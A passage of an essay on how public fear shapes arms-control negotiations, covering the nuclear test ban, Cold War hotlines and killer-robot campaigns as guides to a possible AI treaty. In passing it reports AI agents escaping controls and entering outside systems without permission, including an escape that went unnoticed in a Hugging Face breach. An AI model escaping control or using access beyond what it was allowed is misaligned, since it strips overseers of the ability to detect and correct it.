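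The Bonn case suggests that public fear can affect a negotiation without winning over a majority or the head of government, if it strengthens officials who already want a deal. The Los Angeles Times reported that in September 2026 Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate with China about AI at all. The Bonn case also shows why a leader's own account of pressure at home is poor evidence, since anyone who took Schmidt at his word would have misunderstood what he wanted.

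### A worked example

Suppose two states are negotiating an AI agreement, and its strictness is rated from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a full ban). State A could ratify anything from 20 to 60, and state B anything from 10 to 35. These numbers are invented.

| | A can ratify | B can ratify | Possible agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 to 60 | 10 to 35 | 20 to 35 |
| Fear rises only in A | 40 to 80 | 10 to 35 | None |
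| Fear rises in both | 40 to 80 | 30 to 55 | 40 to 55 |

A deal is possible when the ranges of strictness that the two states will accept overlap. At the start, both would accept any treaty between 20 and 35. When fear rises only in A, the weakest treaty A will accept rises to 40, but the strictest B will accept is still 35. The talks fail even though people in A want limits on AI more than before. If B's public or leaders also become more afraid, the two states can agree again, on a stricter treaty than they could have signed at the start.

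Putnam's claims are mostly about the size of win-sets. In this example the sizes stay at 40 points for A and 25 for B, and only the positions change. Fear on one side alone can therefore block a deal without making that side less flexible.

This result assumes that fear raises A's lower limit as well as its upper one. Frightened people in A should prefer a treaty at 35 if the alternative is no limits at all. If fear raised only A's upper limit, A could ratify anything from 20 to 80, and the two states could still agree on 20 to 35.

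The lower limit might rise anyway. Legislators may think that a weak treaty would create false confidence and reduce the pressure for a better one, or fear that it would stop them from passing stricter laws at home. A smaller rise could even help A. If its lower limit went from 20 to 30, any deal would have to fall between 30 and 35, which would rule out the weakest treaties that B would have liked.

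### The campaign against nuclear testing

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat outside the announced danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Shoppers in Japan stopped buying tuna, and by August 1955 more than 30 million Japanese had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. In April 1954 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

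Research on fallout made people far from the test sites afraid too. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, settles on grass and passes into cows' milk. Because it behaves chemically like calcium, it collects in children's bones and teeth. From late 1958, scientists and volunteers in St Louis asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth, and found that strontium-90 levels in the teeth rose as testing increased.

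Scientists disagreed about how much fallout from nuclear tests mattered. Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, warned that it would cause many cancers and birth defects, and in January 1958 he gave the UN a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Edward Teller, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, compared the danger to that of being an ounce overweight. Part of the dispute was about how to present the risk. If fallout gave each of three billion people a one in 100,000 chance of fatal cancer, each person's risk would be small, but 30,000 people would die.

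Protest against nuclear weapons grew in several countries. Americans founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957, and British campaigners marched to the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston at Easter 1958. In November 1961 tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day strike for peace.

#### What Americans told pollsters

Gallup asked Americans about testing throughout the period.

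| Year | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Should the United States stop testing hydrogen bombs? | About one in five said yes |
| 1957 | Should it stop if all other countries do, including the Soviet Union? | Nearly two-thirds said yes |
| 1958 | Should it stop testing? | About three in ten said yes |
| 1959 | Should the existing halt continue for another year? | About three-quarters said yes |
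| 1961 | Should the United States resume testing? | Just over half said yes |
| 1963 | Should the Senate approve the test-ban treaty? | Just over six in ten said yes |

*Questions in paraphrase, results rounded.*

These answers show that many Americans wanted both sides to stop testing, but far fewer wanted their own country to stop alone, even in the spring of 1958, just after the Soviet Union announced a halt. Opposition to testing did not rise steadily, and by July 1961, with talks stalled, a majority wanted to test again. In Putnam's terms, the American win-set included a mutual ban from about 1957, but not a one-sided ban.

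#### Why a full ban failed and a partial one succeeded

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a test ban in Geneva in October 1958 and soon stopped testing. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

Underground testing was the main obstacle to a full ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. By early 1963 they had reduced their demand to seven inspections a year, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept no more than three. He told Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between the leaders, that he had talked his ministers into accepting three and that the American demand for more had made him look foolish. Kennedy doubted that the Senate would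 accept only three. Both men may have exaggerated their troubles at home to get better terms.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, avoided the need for inspections. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance, and allowed underground tests to continue.

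This compromise also removed most of the fallout. SANE and most other campaigners wanted a full ban, but they supported the treaty as a first step. Fear had therefore made Americans willing to accept a stricter agreement without making the campaigners reject a weaker one, and under those conditions one side's fear does not block a deal.

#### Public pressure, the missile crisis and strategic interest

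Historians disagree about how much the protesters achieved. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives them much of the credit. One of his best pieces of evidence is a remark Dwight Eisenhower made in private, and so not to flatter voters. In August 1958, he told advisers who wanted more nuclear tests that world opinion was more powerful than thermonuclear weapons in forcing the United States to follow certain policies.

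Benjamin Greene's *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate* (2007) puts more weight on experts. In Greene's account, Eisenhower had long been interested in a ban, but until 1957 he heard mostly from scientists and officials who opposed one. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite that October, he brought in new science advisers, who told him that a ban could be verified well enough and would serve American interests. American voters had not forced him to act. He had easily won the 1956 presidential election against Adlai Stevenson, who called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests during the campaign.

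Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), sees the treaty as part of a wider settlement in Europe, in which Moscow's main concern was to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Kennedy also wanted to stop China from getting the bomb, and told his envoy to Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would help. Both leaders would have had these motives without the protests.

Western governments were willing to sign something very like the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a draft of a partial treaty in August 1962. Khrushchev rejected both. The crisis is the most popular explanation for the treaty, because the leaders signed within ten months of coming close to nuclear war, but only the Soviet position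 had changed.

Public pressure explains the Western offer well, because the offer concentrated on fallout, the part of testing that people feared most. Soviet citizens could not organise a comparable campaign, so Khrushchev's acceptance is better explained by the missile crisis, his worsening quarrel with China and the large series of tests he had just completed. Without the protests, the two governments might still have limited testing in the 1960s to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but they would have had less reason to start with atmospheric tests.

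Kennedy then had to persuade the public and the Senate. In early August 1963 congressional mail was running about 15 to 1 against the treaty, and he thought he might not get two-thirds of the Senate. He encouraged Cousins and other supporters to run a national campaign, and promised the military a vigorous programme of underground tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September. Letters to Congress had been a bad guide to public opinion, which Gallup found that month to favour the treaty. The United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, but the protest movement shrank once the tests were underground.

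### Whether leaders follow opinion

Researchers can't use the test-ban record to separate the effect of public opinion from everything else that Eisenhower and Kennedy were thinking about. To isolate that effect, they can run experiments in which some politicians receive information about public opinion and others don't.

In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. The legislators who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2020) asked members of Israel's parliament about a hypothetical military crisis. Those who read that the public favoured force were more willing to use it, and they expected serious political damage if they defied the public. Jonathan Chu and Stefano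 Recchia (2022) found that information about public opinion also affected what British members of parliament wanted to do in the South China Sea.

In 2005, Lawrence Jacobs and Benjamin Page compared several decades of surveys of US foreign policy officials, business leaders, experts and the public. They found that officials' views followed those of business leaders most closely, then those of experts, and that the public had little or no influence. This finding is compatible with the results of the experiments. Politicians may respond when a researcher gives them a clear poll on a single question, but they rarely get one otherwise, and lobbyists compete for their attention. The experiments also tested legislators, whereas presidents and their staff conduct most negotiations.

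A survey experiment could describe a specific AI treaty and randomly vary whether China has signed it, whether foreign inspectors may enter American laboratories, and how much the treaty would reduce economic growth. The answers would be more useful to a negotiator than those from the Fox News poll in which American voters split almost evenly over international coordination, because that poll's question included none of these details.

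#### When opinion favours competition

Politicians who follow public opinion will not necessarily seek an agreement. *Public Opinion and National Security* (Singer, 2024), an Oxford doctoral thesis, used surveys and natural experiments to study how people respond to security problems involving new technology. It found that people in Britain prefer to buy such technology from friendly countries. It also found that people in Taiwan, whose dominance in advanced computer chips may discourage a Chinese attack, become more willing to bear economic costs when they face competition from an adversary. In Israel, people responded hawkishly to attacks even when the Iron Dome missile defence system protected them from most of the physical danger.

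These findings suggest that public opinion can also narrow a win-set by favoring competition over limits. Voters who accept higher prices to stay ahead of a rival make it easier for their government to keep competing, and they may punish it for accepting limits. The Israeli result suggests that making people safer does not necessarily make them more willing to compromise.

However, Singer did not study an AI treaty, and Britain, Taiwan and Israel are very different from the United States and China. Taiwan and Israel face neighbours that threaten to attack them. If people came to see an uncontrollable machine as the adversary, their willingness to make sacrifices might also help an agreement, since limits on AI would require sacrifices too.

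### China and the anger over data centres

In the United States in 2026, public unease about AI reached politicians mostly through opposition to new data centres. On 18 July, opponents held 142 protests in 42 states. Humans First, a group co-founded by a former Tea Party activist, organised the protests, and Texas had the most, the South China Morning Post reported. A July Fox News poll found that 70% of respondents, including 60% of Republicans, opposed an AI data centre in their area, according to The Straits Times' *China ‘could not be happier’* (2026).

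Members of the administration said China was behind this resistance. In May the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, called it foreign propaganda, and Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a large data centre in Utah, said Chinese accounts were funding it with hundreds of millions of dollars. The Washington Post found that neither man offered concrete evidence, and that O'Leary's team could identify only tens of thousands of dollars of possibly foreign money.

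Trump changed his position over the summer. Prokerala's *Trump dismisses concerns on China backing opposition to data centre projects* reports that when a reporter asked him on 4 June whether he was concerned that China was funding the movement against data centres, he answered, "No, I'm not worried about it," and mentioned his good meeting with Xi. UDN reported that by 4 August he was telling Fox News that China was a large part of the reason for the opposition and was spending heavily on it. On 31 August he said only that China "could not be happier" with the movement.

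There was some truth in Trump's accusation that China was driving anger at US data centres. In June OpenAI blocked two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to write posts saying that data centres raised electricity prices. But some of the posts had only three views, and OpenAI said it was not claiming that foreigners had manufactured the whole debate, according to Key4biz's *Data center, per Trump e Silicon Valley la Cina dietro la proteste*. In The Star's *Trump says China is driving anger at US data centres* (2026), residents near a site in Virginia complained of noise, fumes and gas turbines. Vice-President JD Vance told reporters that nearly all of the backlash came from places where a data centre meant higher utility bills.

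Blaming China could make any concession to Beijing harder to defend at home. But Trump still hosted Xi in September, so the claim may have been meant mainly for voters. Hindustan Times' *Upset About Data Centers?* linked it to his wider campaign message that left-wing extremists had taken over the Democratic Party.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which put the fear of losing sovereignty to machines into legal language. The bill would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

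The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their right to exist. US policy would also be to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development abroad.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is broader than the usual one, and a regulator could argue that some existing systems already match people across a "broad range" of tasks. The order of events would also matter in negotiations. The United States would stop before asking others to do the same, whereas Baruch had insisted on working controls before the United States gave up its bombs. A foreign government could benefit from the American pause without offering anything in return, although export controls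 would give Washington some leverage.

The evidence of what prompted the bill is fairly good. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders' office called the bill necessary because systems made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controls or entered outside systems without permission. The Los Angeles Times reported that Connor Leahy's group, ControlAI, advised Sanders on the bill. But Sanders had been attacking large technology companies for years, and some of the bill's supporters also had older reasons to oppose them. *Congress*, a petition for the bill by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, warns that AI could wipe out humanity.

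In September, ten House members from both parties made a less drastic demand. Citing the agents that had escaped, they urged their leaders to speed up existing AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. This is closer to what most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted.

### The November midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, and anger over data centres helped shape several important races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that in Texas and Ohio, where companies were building many data centres, Gina Hinojosa and Sherrod Brown used voters' unease about the centres to defeat Republican incumbents.

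Two networks of political groups spent heavily on AI policy. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the amounts and the networks' results in races for Congress.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Prominent backers | Anthropic and Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen and other technology investors |
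| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of public opinion, because the group backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at competitive races and counted the cryptocurrency and AI industries' money together. The side they backed had lost nine of the twelve such races called by the morning after the election. Much of that money came from cryptocurrency companies, so the result doesn't measure how voters reacted to AI money alone.

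In June, Leading the Future spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for a House seat. Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. But Bores's defeat mobilised campaigners for AI safety, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested, NDTV Profit reported. By late October the industry's political groups were changing their tactics in response to a backlash from both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

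Candidates who changed or qualified their positions are better evidence of public influence than candidates who won. The industry-funded group Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, but he then publicly supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, also called for federal guardrails on AI.

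The Democratic victory had other causes. The Straits Times noted that the war with Iran had raised the cost of living and that Republicans were already at risk of losing Congress before data centres became a prominent issue. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought that AI would do society more harm than good, but they didn't necessarily choose a candidate for that reason.

It is also unclear what the result means for an international agreement. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, but they can do so without China's consent, and people who object to a noisy data centre may have no view on a treaty. Local limits could even weaken an American negotiator, because China would have less reason to make concessions in return for restraint that American voters were imposing anyway. A few candidates did raise broader fears about AI. Jon Ossoff, who won re-election to the Senate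 in Georgia, spoke on election night of technology leaders who build bunkers while warning that their own products could cause human extinction.

The new Congress would not sit until January 2027. Supporters of regulation would still need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate and enough votes in both houses to override a presidential veto. A treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate, and only the president could negotiate it. Democrats can use their majority to hold hearings sooner, and Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas, Miller and colleagues reported. Hearings could show company records about escaped agents to the public and to foreign governments that are deciding how much of the American alarm to believe.

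## How fear of accidental war led to hotlines

In the 1950s, people feared nuclear fallout, but they also feared that a radar fault, a garbled order or a deranged pilot would start a war that neither government had chosen. Of all the Cold War fears, this one most resembles the fear of losing sovereignty to machines, because in both cases events move too fast for the people who are supposed to decide. The fear of accidental war helped bring about two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1963 and 1971, though public alarm contributed less than the famous films on the subject might suggest.

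### The Soviet complaint of April 1958

In 1958 the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers, worried that a Soviet attack would destroy them on the ground. It responded with a procedure called Fail Safe. Bombers would take off on a serious warning, fly to a set point and turn back unless they received a further order to attack, so they would return if their radios failed.

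General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, explained the reasoning to the other service chiefs in a memo, published by the U.S. State Department as *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. He expected future radars to pick up false targets. Missiles can't be recalled, but bombers could take off on a doubtful warning "without the slightest risk should the alert prove to be false". On 1 March 1958 he told SAC to launch its alert bombers automatically in a defence emergency. The public could also read about the procedure in Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, which explained that SAC declared an alert whenever unidentifiable shapes appeared on American radar.

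White had considered what American crews would do, but not how Soviet radar operators would interpret approaching bombers. On 18 April the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, argued that if Soviet bombers also took off on false signals, each fleet would detect the other and conclude that a real attack had begun. The Soviet Union asked the UN Security Council to stop the flights.

On 2 May the Council voted on a United States proposal for an international inspection zone in the Arctic, where each side could watch for an attack by the other. Ten members voted for it and the Soviet Union vetoed it. The Soviet resolution against the flights then lost by nine votes to one, with Sweden abstaining. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958), the American delegate, Henry Cabot Lodge, said that Moscow wanted to keep American bombers on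 the ground as "sitting ducks for a surprise attack". The Soviet delegate, Arkady Sobolev, called the inspection plan propaganda.

Moscow was certainly making propaganda itself. The US Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958) reports 119 Soviet broadcast commentaries on the subject between late November 1957 and mid-April 1958, and another 249 in the two weeks after Gromyko's protest. Only 18 of these 368 went to Soviet listeners. The Soviet government was trying to frighten people in Europe and North America, whose governments had to worry about voters.

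The danger also worried leaders in private. On 7 March, six days after White's order, Dwight Eisenhower discussed a Soviet protest about an American plane that had allegedly crossed the Soviet border. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the incident, he thought such flights could start a nuclear war by miscalculation. His military advisers had told him he must retaliate if Soviet planes seemed to be heading for the United States, and he supposed Soviet leaders might reason the same way. He did not apply this reasoning to Fail Safe, whose safeguards seem to have satisfied him. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter* shows that when Gromyko complained, Eisenhower was upset mainly about the publicity, since the Defense Department had apparently approved the news releases that prompted the protest.

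### The Geneva conference on surprise attack

On 10 November 1958, experts from five Western and five Soviet bloc countries met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent a surprise attack. The Western governments wanted a technical discussion of inspection and observation. The Soviet government held that inspection would be useless without steps towards disarmament.

Both sides wanted to keep military information secret. According to a U.S. State Department record, William Foster, who led the American delegation, said afterwards that keeping missile bases secret was as good for the Soviet Union as hardening them against attack. An inspector who could confirm that a base was quiet would also learn its location, making it easier to target. A document listed in the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* shows that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the size, location and readiness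 of forces kept out of the talks. It seems unlikely that anyone could have made a surprise attack much less likely without discussing readiness.

The conference ended without agreement. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, concluded that inspection wouldn't have been enough anyway, because no inspector could watch missile submarines.

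### "Fail-Safe", "Dr. Strangelove" and the Air Force

In 1958 the British writer Peter George published *Red Alert*, a novel in which a deranged American general orders his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. In Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's best-seller *Fail-Safe* (1962), a technical fault sends the attack order instead, and the crews are trained to ignore any voice that tries to call them back. The president telephones the Soviet leader and helps him shoot down the bombers. One still gets through to Moscow, and the president has New York destroyed to prove that the attack was an accident.

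Stanley Kubrick turned *Red Alert* into the black comedy *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) and added a Soviet "doomsday machine", which responds to any nuclear attack by destroying life on Earth. Its builders made it impossible to switch off because they thought an enemy would fear it more if no human could intervene.

Critics replied that the novelists had misunderstood the system. The philosopher Sidney Hook argued in *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* (1963) that the book greatly exaggerated the chance of such an accident. The real procedure supported his argument, because bombers turned back if a signal was lost. But false alarms did happen. In April 1962, six months before *Fail-Safe* appeared, Fryklund's *4-Minute Nightmare* reported in the Washington Star that in late 1961 signals at SAC headquarters had suggested an attack. Crews rushed bombers loaded with hydrogen bombs to the runways and waited four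 minutes before SAC found that the alarm was false.

*The Air Force versus Hollywood* (Burr, 2010) describes "SAC Command Post", a documentary the Air Force made in 1963 and 1964 because it was worried about its image. The film shows how tightly the president controlled nuclear weapons and how hard an unauthorised launch would be. Burr found no evidence that anyone ever screened it. He suggests that officials may have thought a film about SAC's readiness for war would embarrass Lyndon Johnson, who was trying to improve relations with Moscow.

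The documentary left out that Eisenhower had authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies without asking the president, and that bomber crews were physically able to use theirs without orders. *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a general exploits such an arrangement, was closer to the truth on this point than the Air Force's reply. The fiction clearly made the service defensive, but Burr gives no sign that it changed how SAC handled its weapons.

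### What the hotline required

On 20 June 1963 American and Soviet delegates in Geneva signed a memorandum that set up a direct link between their governments. According to the State Department's account, reproduced in *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, each government had to keep the equipment on its own territory working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The link had teletype machines, which print text, at both ends. A telegraph cable connected them through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup.

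Neither government had to use the hotline or tell the truth on it. The Americans had argued that nobody needed to specify in advance which situations would justify using it, though they thought the hotline should generally be for emergencies.

The memorandum didn't limit any weapons or change any launch procedures. SAC kept flying armed bombers around the clock, a practice much like the one Moscow had complained about in 1958. The United States ended these flights unilaterally after two of the bombers crashed and scattered radioactive material, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. The hotline also couldn't solve the problem the president faces in *Fail-Safe*, where he can talk to Moscow but has to prove he means what he says.

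The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when the United States used it to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. Soviet commanders might otherwise have mistaken those movements for preparations to intervene.

### Public fear or the missile crisis?

The idea of a hotline predates the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which people usually credit for it. The United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April of that year, and the Soviet Union proposed something similar in July. During the crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and by the time Washington had drafted an answer to one Soviet letter, it had received another with tougher demands.

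Some of the earliest support came from outside government. In 1960 Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, published an open letter calling for a direct line, and then pressed Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Khrushchev in person. Thomas Schelling, an economist who advised the US government on nuclear strategy, also promoted the idea, and credited *Red Alert* with making officials take the idea more seriously. Gerard Smith proposed something similar inside the State Department. Other American officials and the Kremlin objected, and the idea made no progress for two years.

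The Cuban Missile Crisis changed how the two governments bargained. In the summer of 1962, the hotline was one item in each side's plan for general disarmament, and the Soviet government would not separate it from the rest. In December, the United States suggested that states could adopt such measures one at a time, and six months later the two governments agreed to set up the hotline. It might have stayed in the larger plans for years if Kennedy and Khrushchev had not experienced how slow their messages were.

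The crisis also frightened the public, so some of its effect could have come through voters, but the terms of the agreement make this unlikely to have been the main route. The hotline addressed the slow messages that had troubled the leaders, not the faulty machines and mad generals that readers of *Fail-Safe* feared. By contrast, the test ban, signed two months later, removed what the public feared most about testing.

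Kennedy also did not need public pressure to get the hotline accepted at home, because the memorandum took effect on signature, without a Senate vote. When he announced it, Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward". Republicans attacked it in their 1964 platform for giving an enemy a direct line before any ally had one, but in Putnam's terms they could not block ratification.

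### The 1971 agreement on accidents

The second agreement came out of the talks on limiting strategic weapons that began in 1969. American and Soviet officials discovered in side discussions that both sides were worried about accidental war, and their delegations set up a working group on it. By then the wave of novels and films had passed and no mass campaign demanded such an agreement, so the officials' own worry was apparently enough to motivate them.

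The two governments signed on 30 September 1971. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* gives the text, under which each government promised to:

- maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and improve them "as it deems necessary";
- tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and try to make its own weapon harmless;
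- tell the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if something interfered with them, where this could create a risk of war;
- announce missile launches in advance if the missiles would fly beyond its own territory towards the other country;
- behave during other unexplained nuclear incidents in a way that reduced the chance of misunderstanding.

Under the agreement, both sides would use the hotline for urgent messages. The agreement has no inspectors and no penalties. Each side decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough and whether an incident is serious enough to report. The agreement also lets both sides keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, which is why false alarms are so dangerous.

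On 9 November 1979 an American warning computer showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The Federation of American Scientists says someone had loaded a training exercise into the system by mistake. Other sensors detected no missiles, and the alarm passed. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Jimmy Carter in a private letter that there should be no errors in such matters. The 1971 agreement did not entitle him to find out what had gone wrong or to insist that the Americans fix it.

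### "WarGames" and a presidential question

In the film *WarGames* (1983), the US military hands control of its missiles to a computer because too many officers refused to launch during a drill. A teenager looking for new games dials into the machine and starts a simulated war, which the computer tries to fight with real missiles.

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on the weekend it came out. On 8 June, according to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he described the plot at a White House meeting about other matters and asked whether something like this could really happen. Kaplan (2016), a journalist who wrote a history of cyber war, reports that General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". A series of studies followed, and in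 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government computers and communications. It gave the National Security Agency, which specialises in codes and electronic spying, a leading role in protecting them.

This is stronger evidence of fiction's influence than anything in the history of the hotline, because Kaplan can trace the steps from the film to the directive. Experts had understood the danger for years, and Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had warned about such break-ins since the 1960s, had advised the screenwriters. The film brought the danger to the attention of the one person who could order a review.

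Reagan asked only about hackers breaking into sensitive computers, and the directive addressed that risk but not the film's other warning, about giving a machine the power to launch missiles. The public had little influence on his response, since he acted within days of the film's release. In 1987, Congress moved responsibility for most civilian government computers to a civilian agency because members distrusted the National Security Agency's new power.

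### Why these agreements were possible

Reagan could sign a directive alone, but an agreement also needed Soviet consent. The fear of war by mistake was much the same in 1958 as in 1963 and 1971, so it can't explain why the earlier proposals failed, but the proposals differed a good deal.

| Proposal | What it would cost | How the other side could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End armed flights towards the Soviet Union, 1958 | More American bombers exposed on the ground | Partly by radar | Rejected |
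| Arctic inspection zone, 1958 | Secrecy about Soviet northern bases | Inspectors and observation | Soviet veto |
| Hotline, 1963 | Equipment and staff | Send a test message | Signed |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Some secrecy about accidents and missile tests | Radar for missile launches, otherwise trust | Signed |

Both governments feared accidental war, and each would suffer if the other misread a signal, so each had a selfish reason to keep the other well informed. Neither had to give up weapons, and they needed little verification because a government that ignored the hotline or concealed a dangerous accident would mostly be increasing its own risk.

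These conditions made agreement easy partly because the agreements required so little. Nobody can show how much they reduced the chance of war, and the most dangerous practices continued. A defender can answer that no larger agreement was available, and that the two governments used the 1963 link for decades. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* notes that Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against interfering in the American election through hacking.

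The 2024 US-Chinese pledge to keep nuclear decisions in human hands met the same conditions. The incident channel for AI discussed in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), which American officials announced before the September 2026 summit, would meet them too. But radar let each Cold War government see the other's missiles for itself, whereas even the owner of an AI agent may not notice that it has escaped, as in the Hugging Face breach. A government can't report an accident that nobody has noticed, and if it did call in time, the other side would still have to decide whether to believe that the attack was an accident.

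## How a campaign against killer robots met the consensus rule

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that would forbid some weapons that armies are already developing, whereas the hotline of 1963 did not restrict any weapons. The campaign appeals to the fear that a machine will decide who dies, which is close to the fear of losing sovereignty to machines. Most governments say they support such a treaty, but they have been discussing it in a forum where any one of 128 states can block a decision. In November 2026 the states there agreed to spend two more years working on a text that may never become law.

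An autonomous weapon picks its own targets once activated, so its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, as Anews explains. Many military drones are not autonomous in this sense because a remote operator chooses the target. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

### The case for a ban

Human rights and disarmament groups formed the campaign in October 2012 and launched it in London in April 2013, when a friendly-looking robot handed out stickers in Parliament Square. Campaigners' central claim is that letting a machine choose whom to kill is morally wrong, however accurate the machine is. They also argue that courts would struggle to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful attack. In Stanford CIS's *Why killer robots ‘must be stopped’*, the campaign's spokesman Peter Asaro added that enemies could hack the weapons, which might also "initiate or escalate conflicts without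 human approval".

A general who launches an autonomous drone loses less authority than Samuel Butler imagined people would lose to machines. He chose to launch it and can choose differently next time, so he has given up only the decision about whom it kills. Campaigners therefore ask for "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. A rule about what people must do doesn't go out of date when the technology changes. But governments can all endorse meaningful human control while disagreeing about how much the person in control must know and how much time he needs to say no.

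The campaigners copied the method that had produced a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. In 1996 an attempt to ban the mines by consensus produced only restrictions. That October Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited willing governments to write their own ban and sign it by the end of 1997. They negotiated in Oslo under rules that let a two-thirds majority outvote the rest. The United States could not get the exceptions it wanted, including one for mines in Korea, and stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

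Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the campaign against landmines, came to the London launch of the campaign against killer robots in 2013. The new campaigners could also point to blinding lasers, which states had banned in 1995 before the weapons spread. But landmine campaigners could show governments people who had lost legs, while in 2013 nobody could produce a victim of a killer robot. The name mostly brought films and novels to mind, as Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) remarked.

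### What the polls show

Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit* (2019) told members that "governments never take action without pressure from civil society", and that they had to show the public was on their side. Polls helped them do this. In December 2018 Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about the use of autonomous weapons in war, and about six in ten opposed it. Opposition was highest in Turkey and South Korea, at around three-quarters, and not much lower in Germany. About six in ten Chinese and Russian respondents and just over half of Americans were opposed. India was the main exception, with about half of respondents in favour. A repeat poll in 28 countries two years later gave much the same overall result.

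Most of those who objected said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and more than half said the weapons would be unaccountable. The campaign's moral argument was therefore also the public's main one, although respondents chose their reasons from a list.

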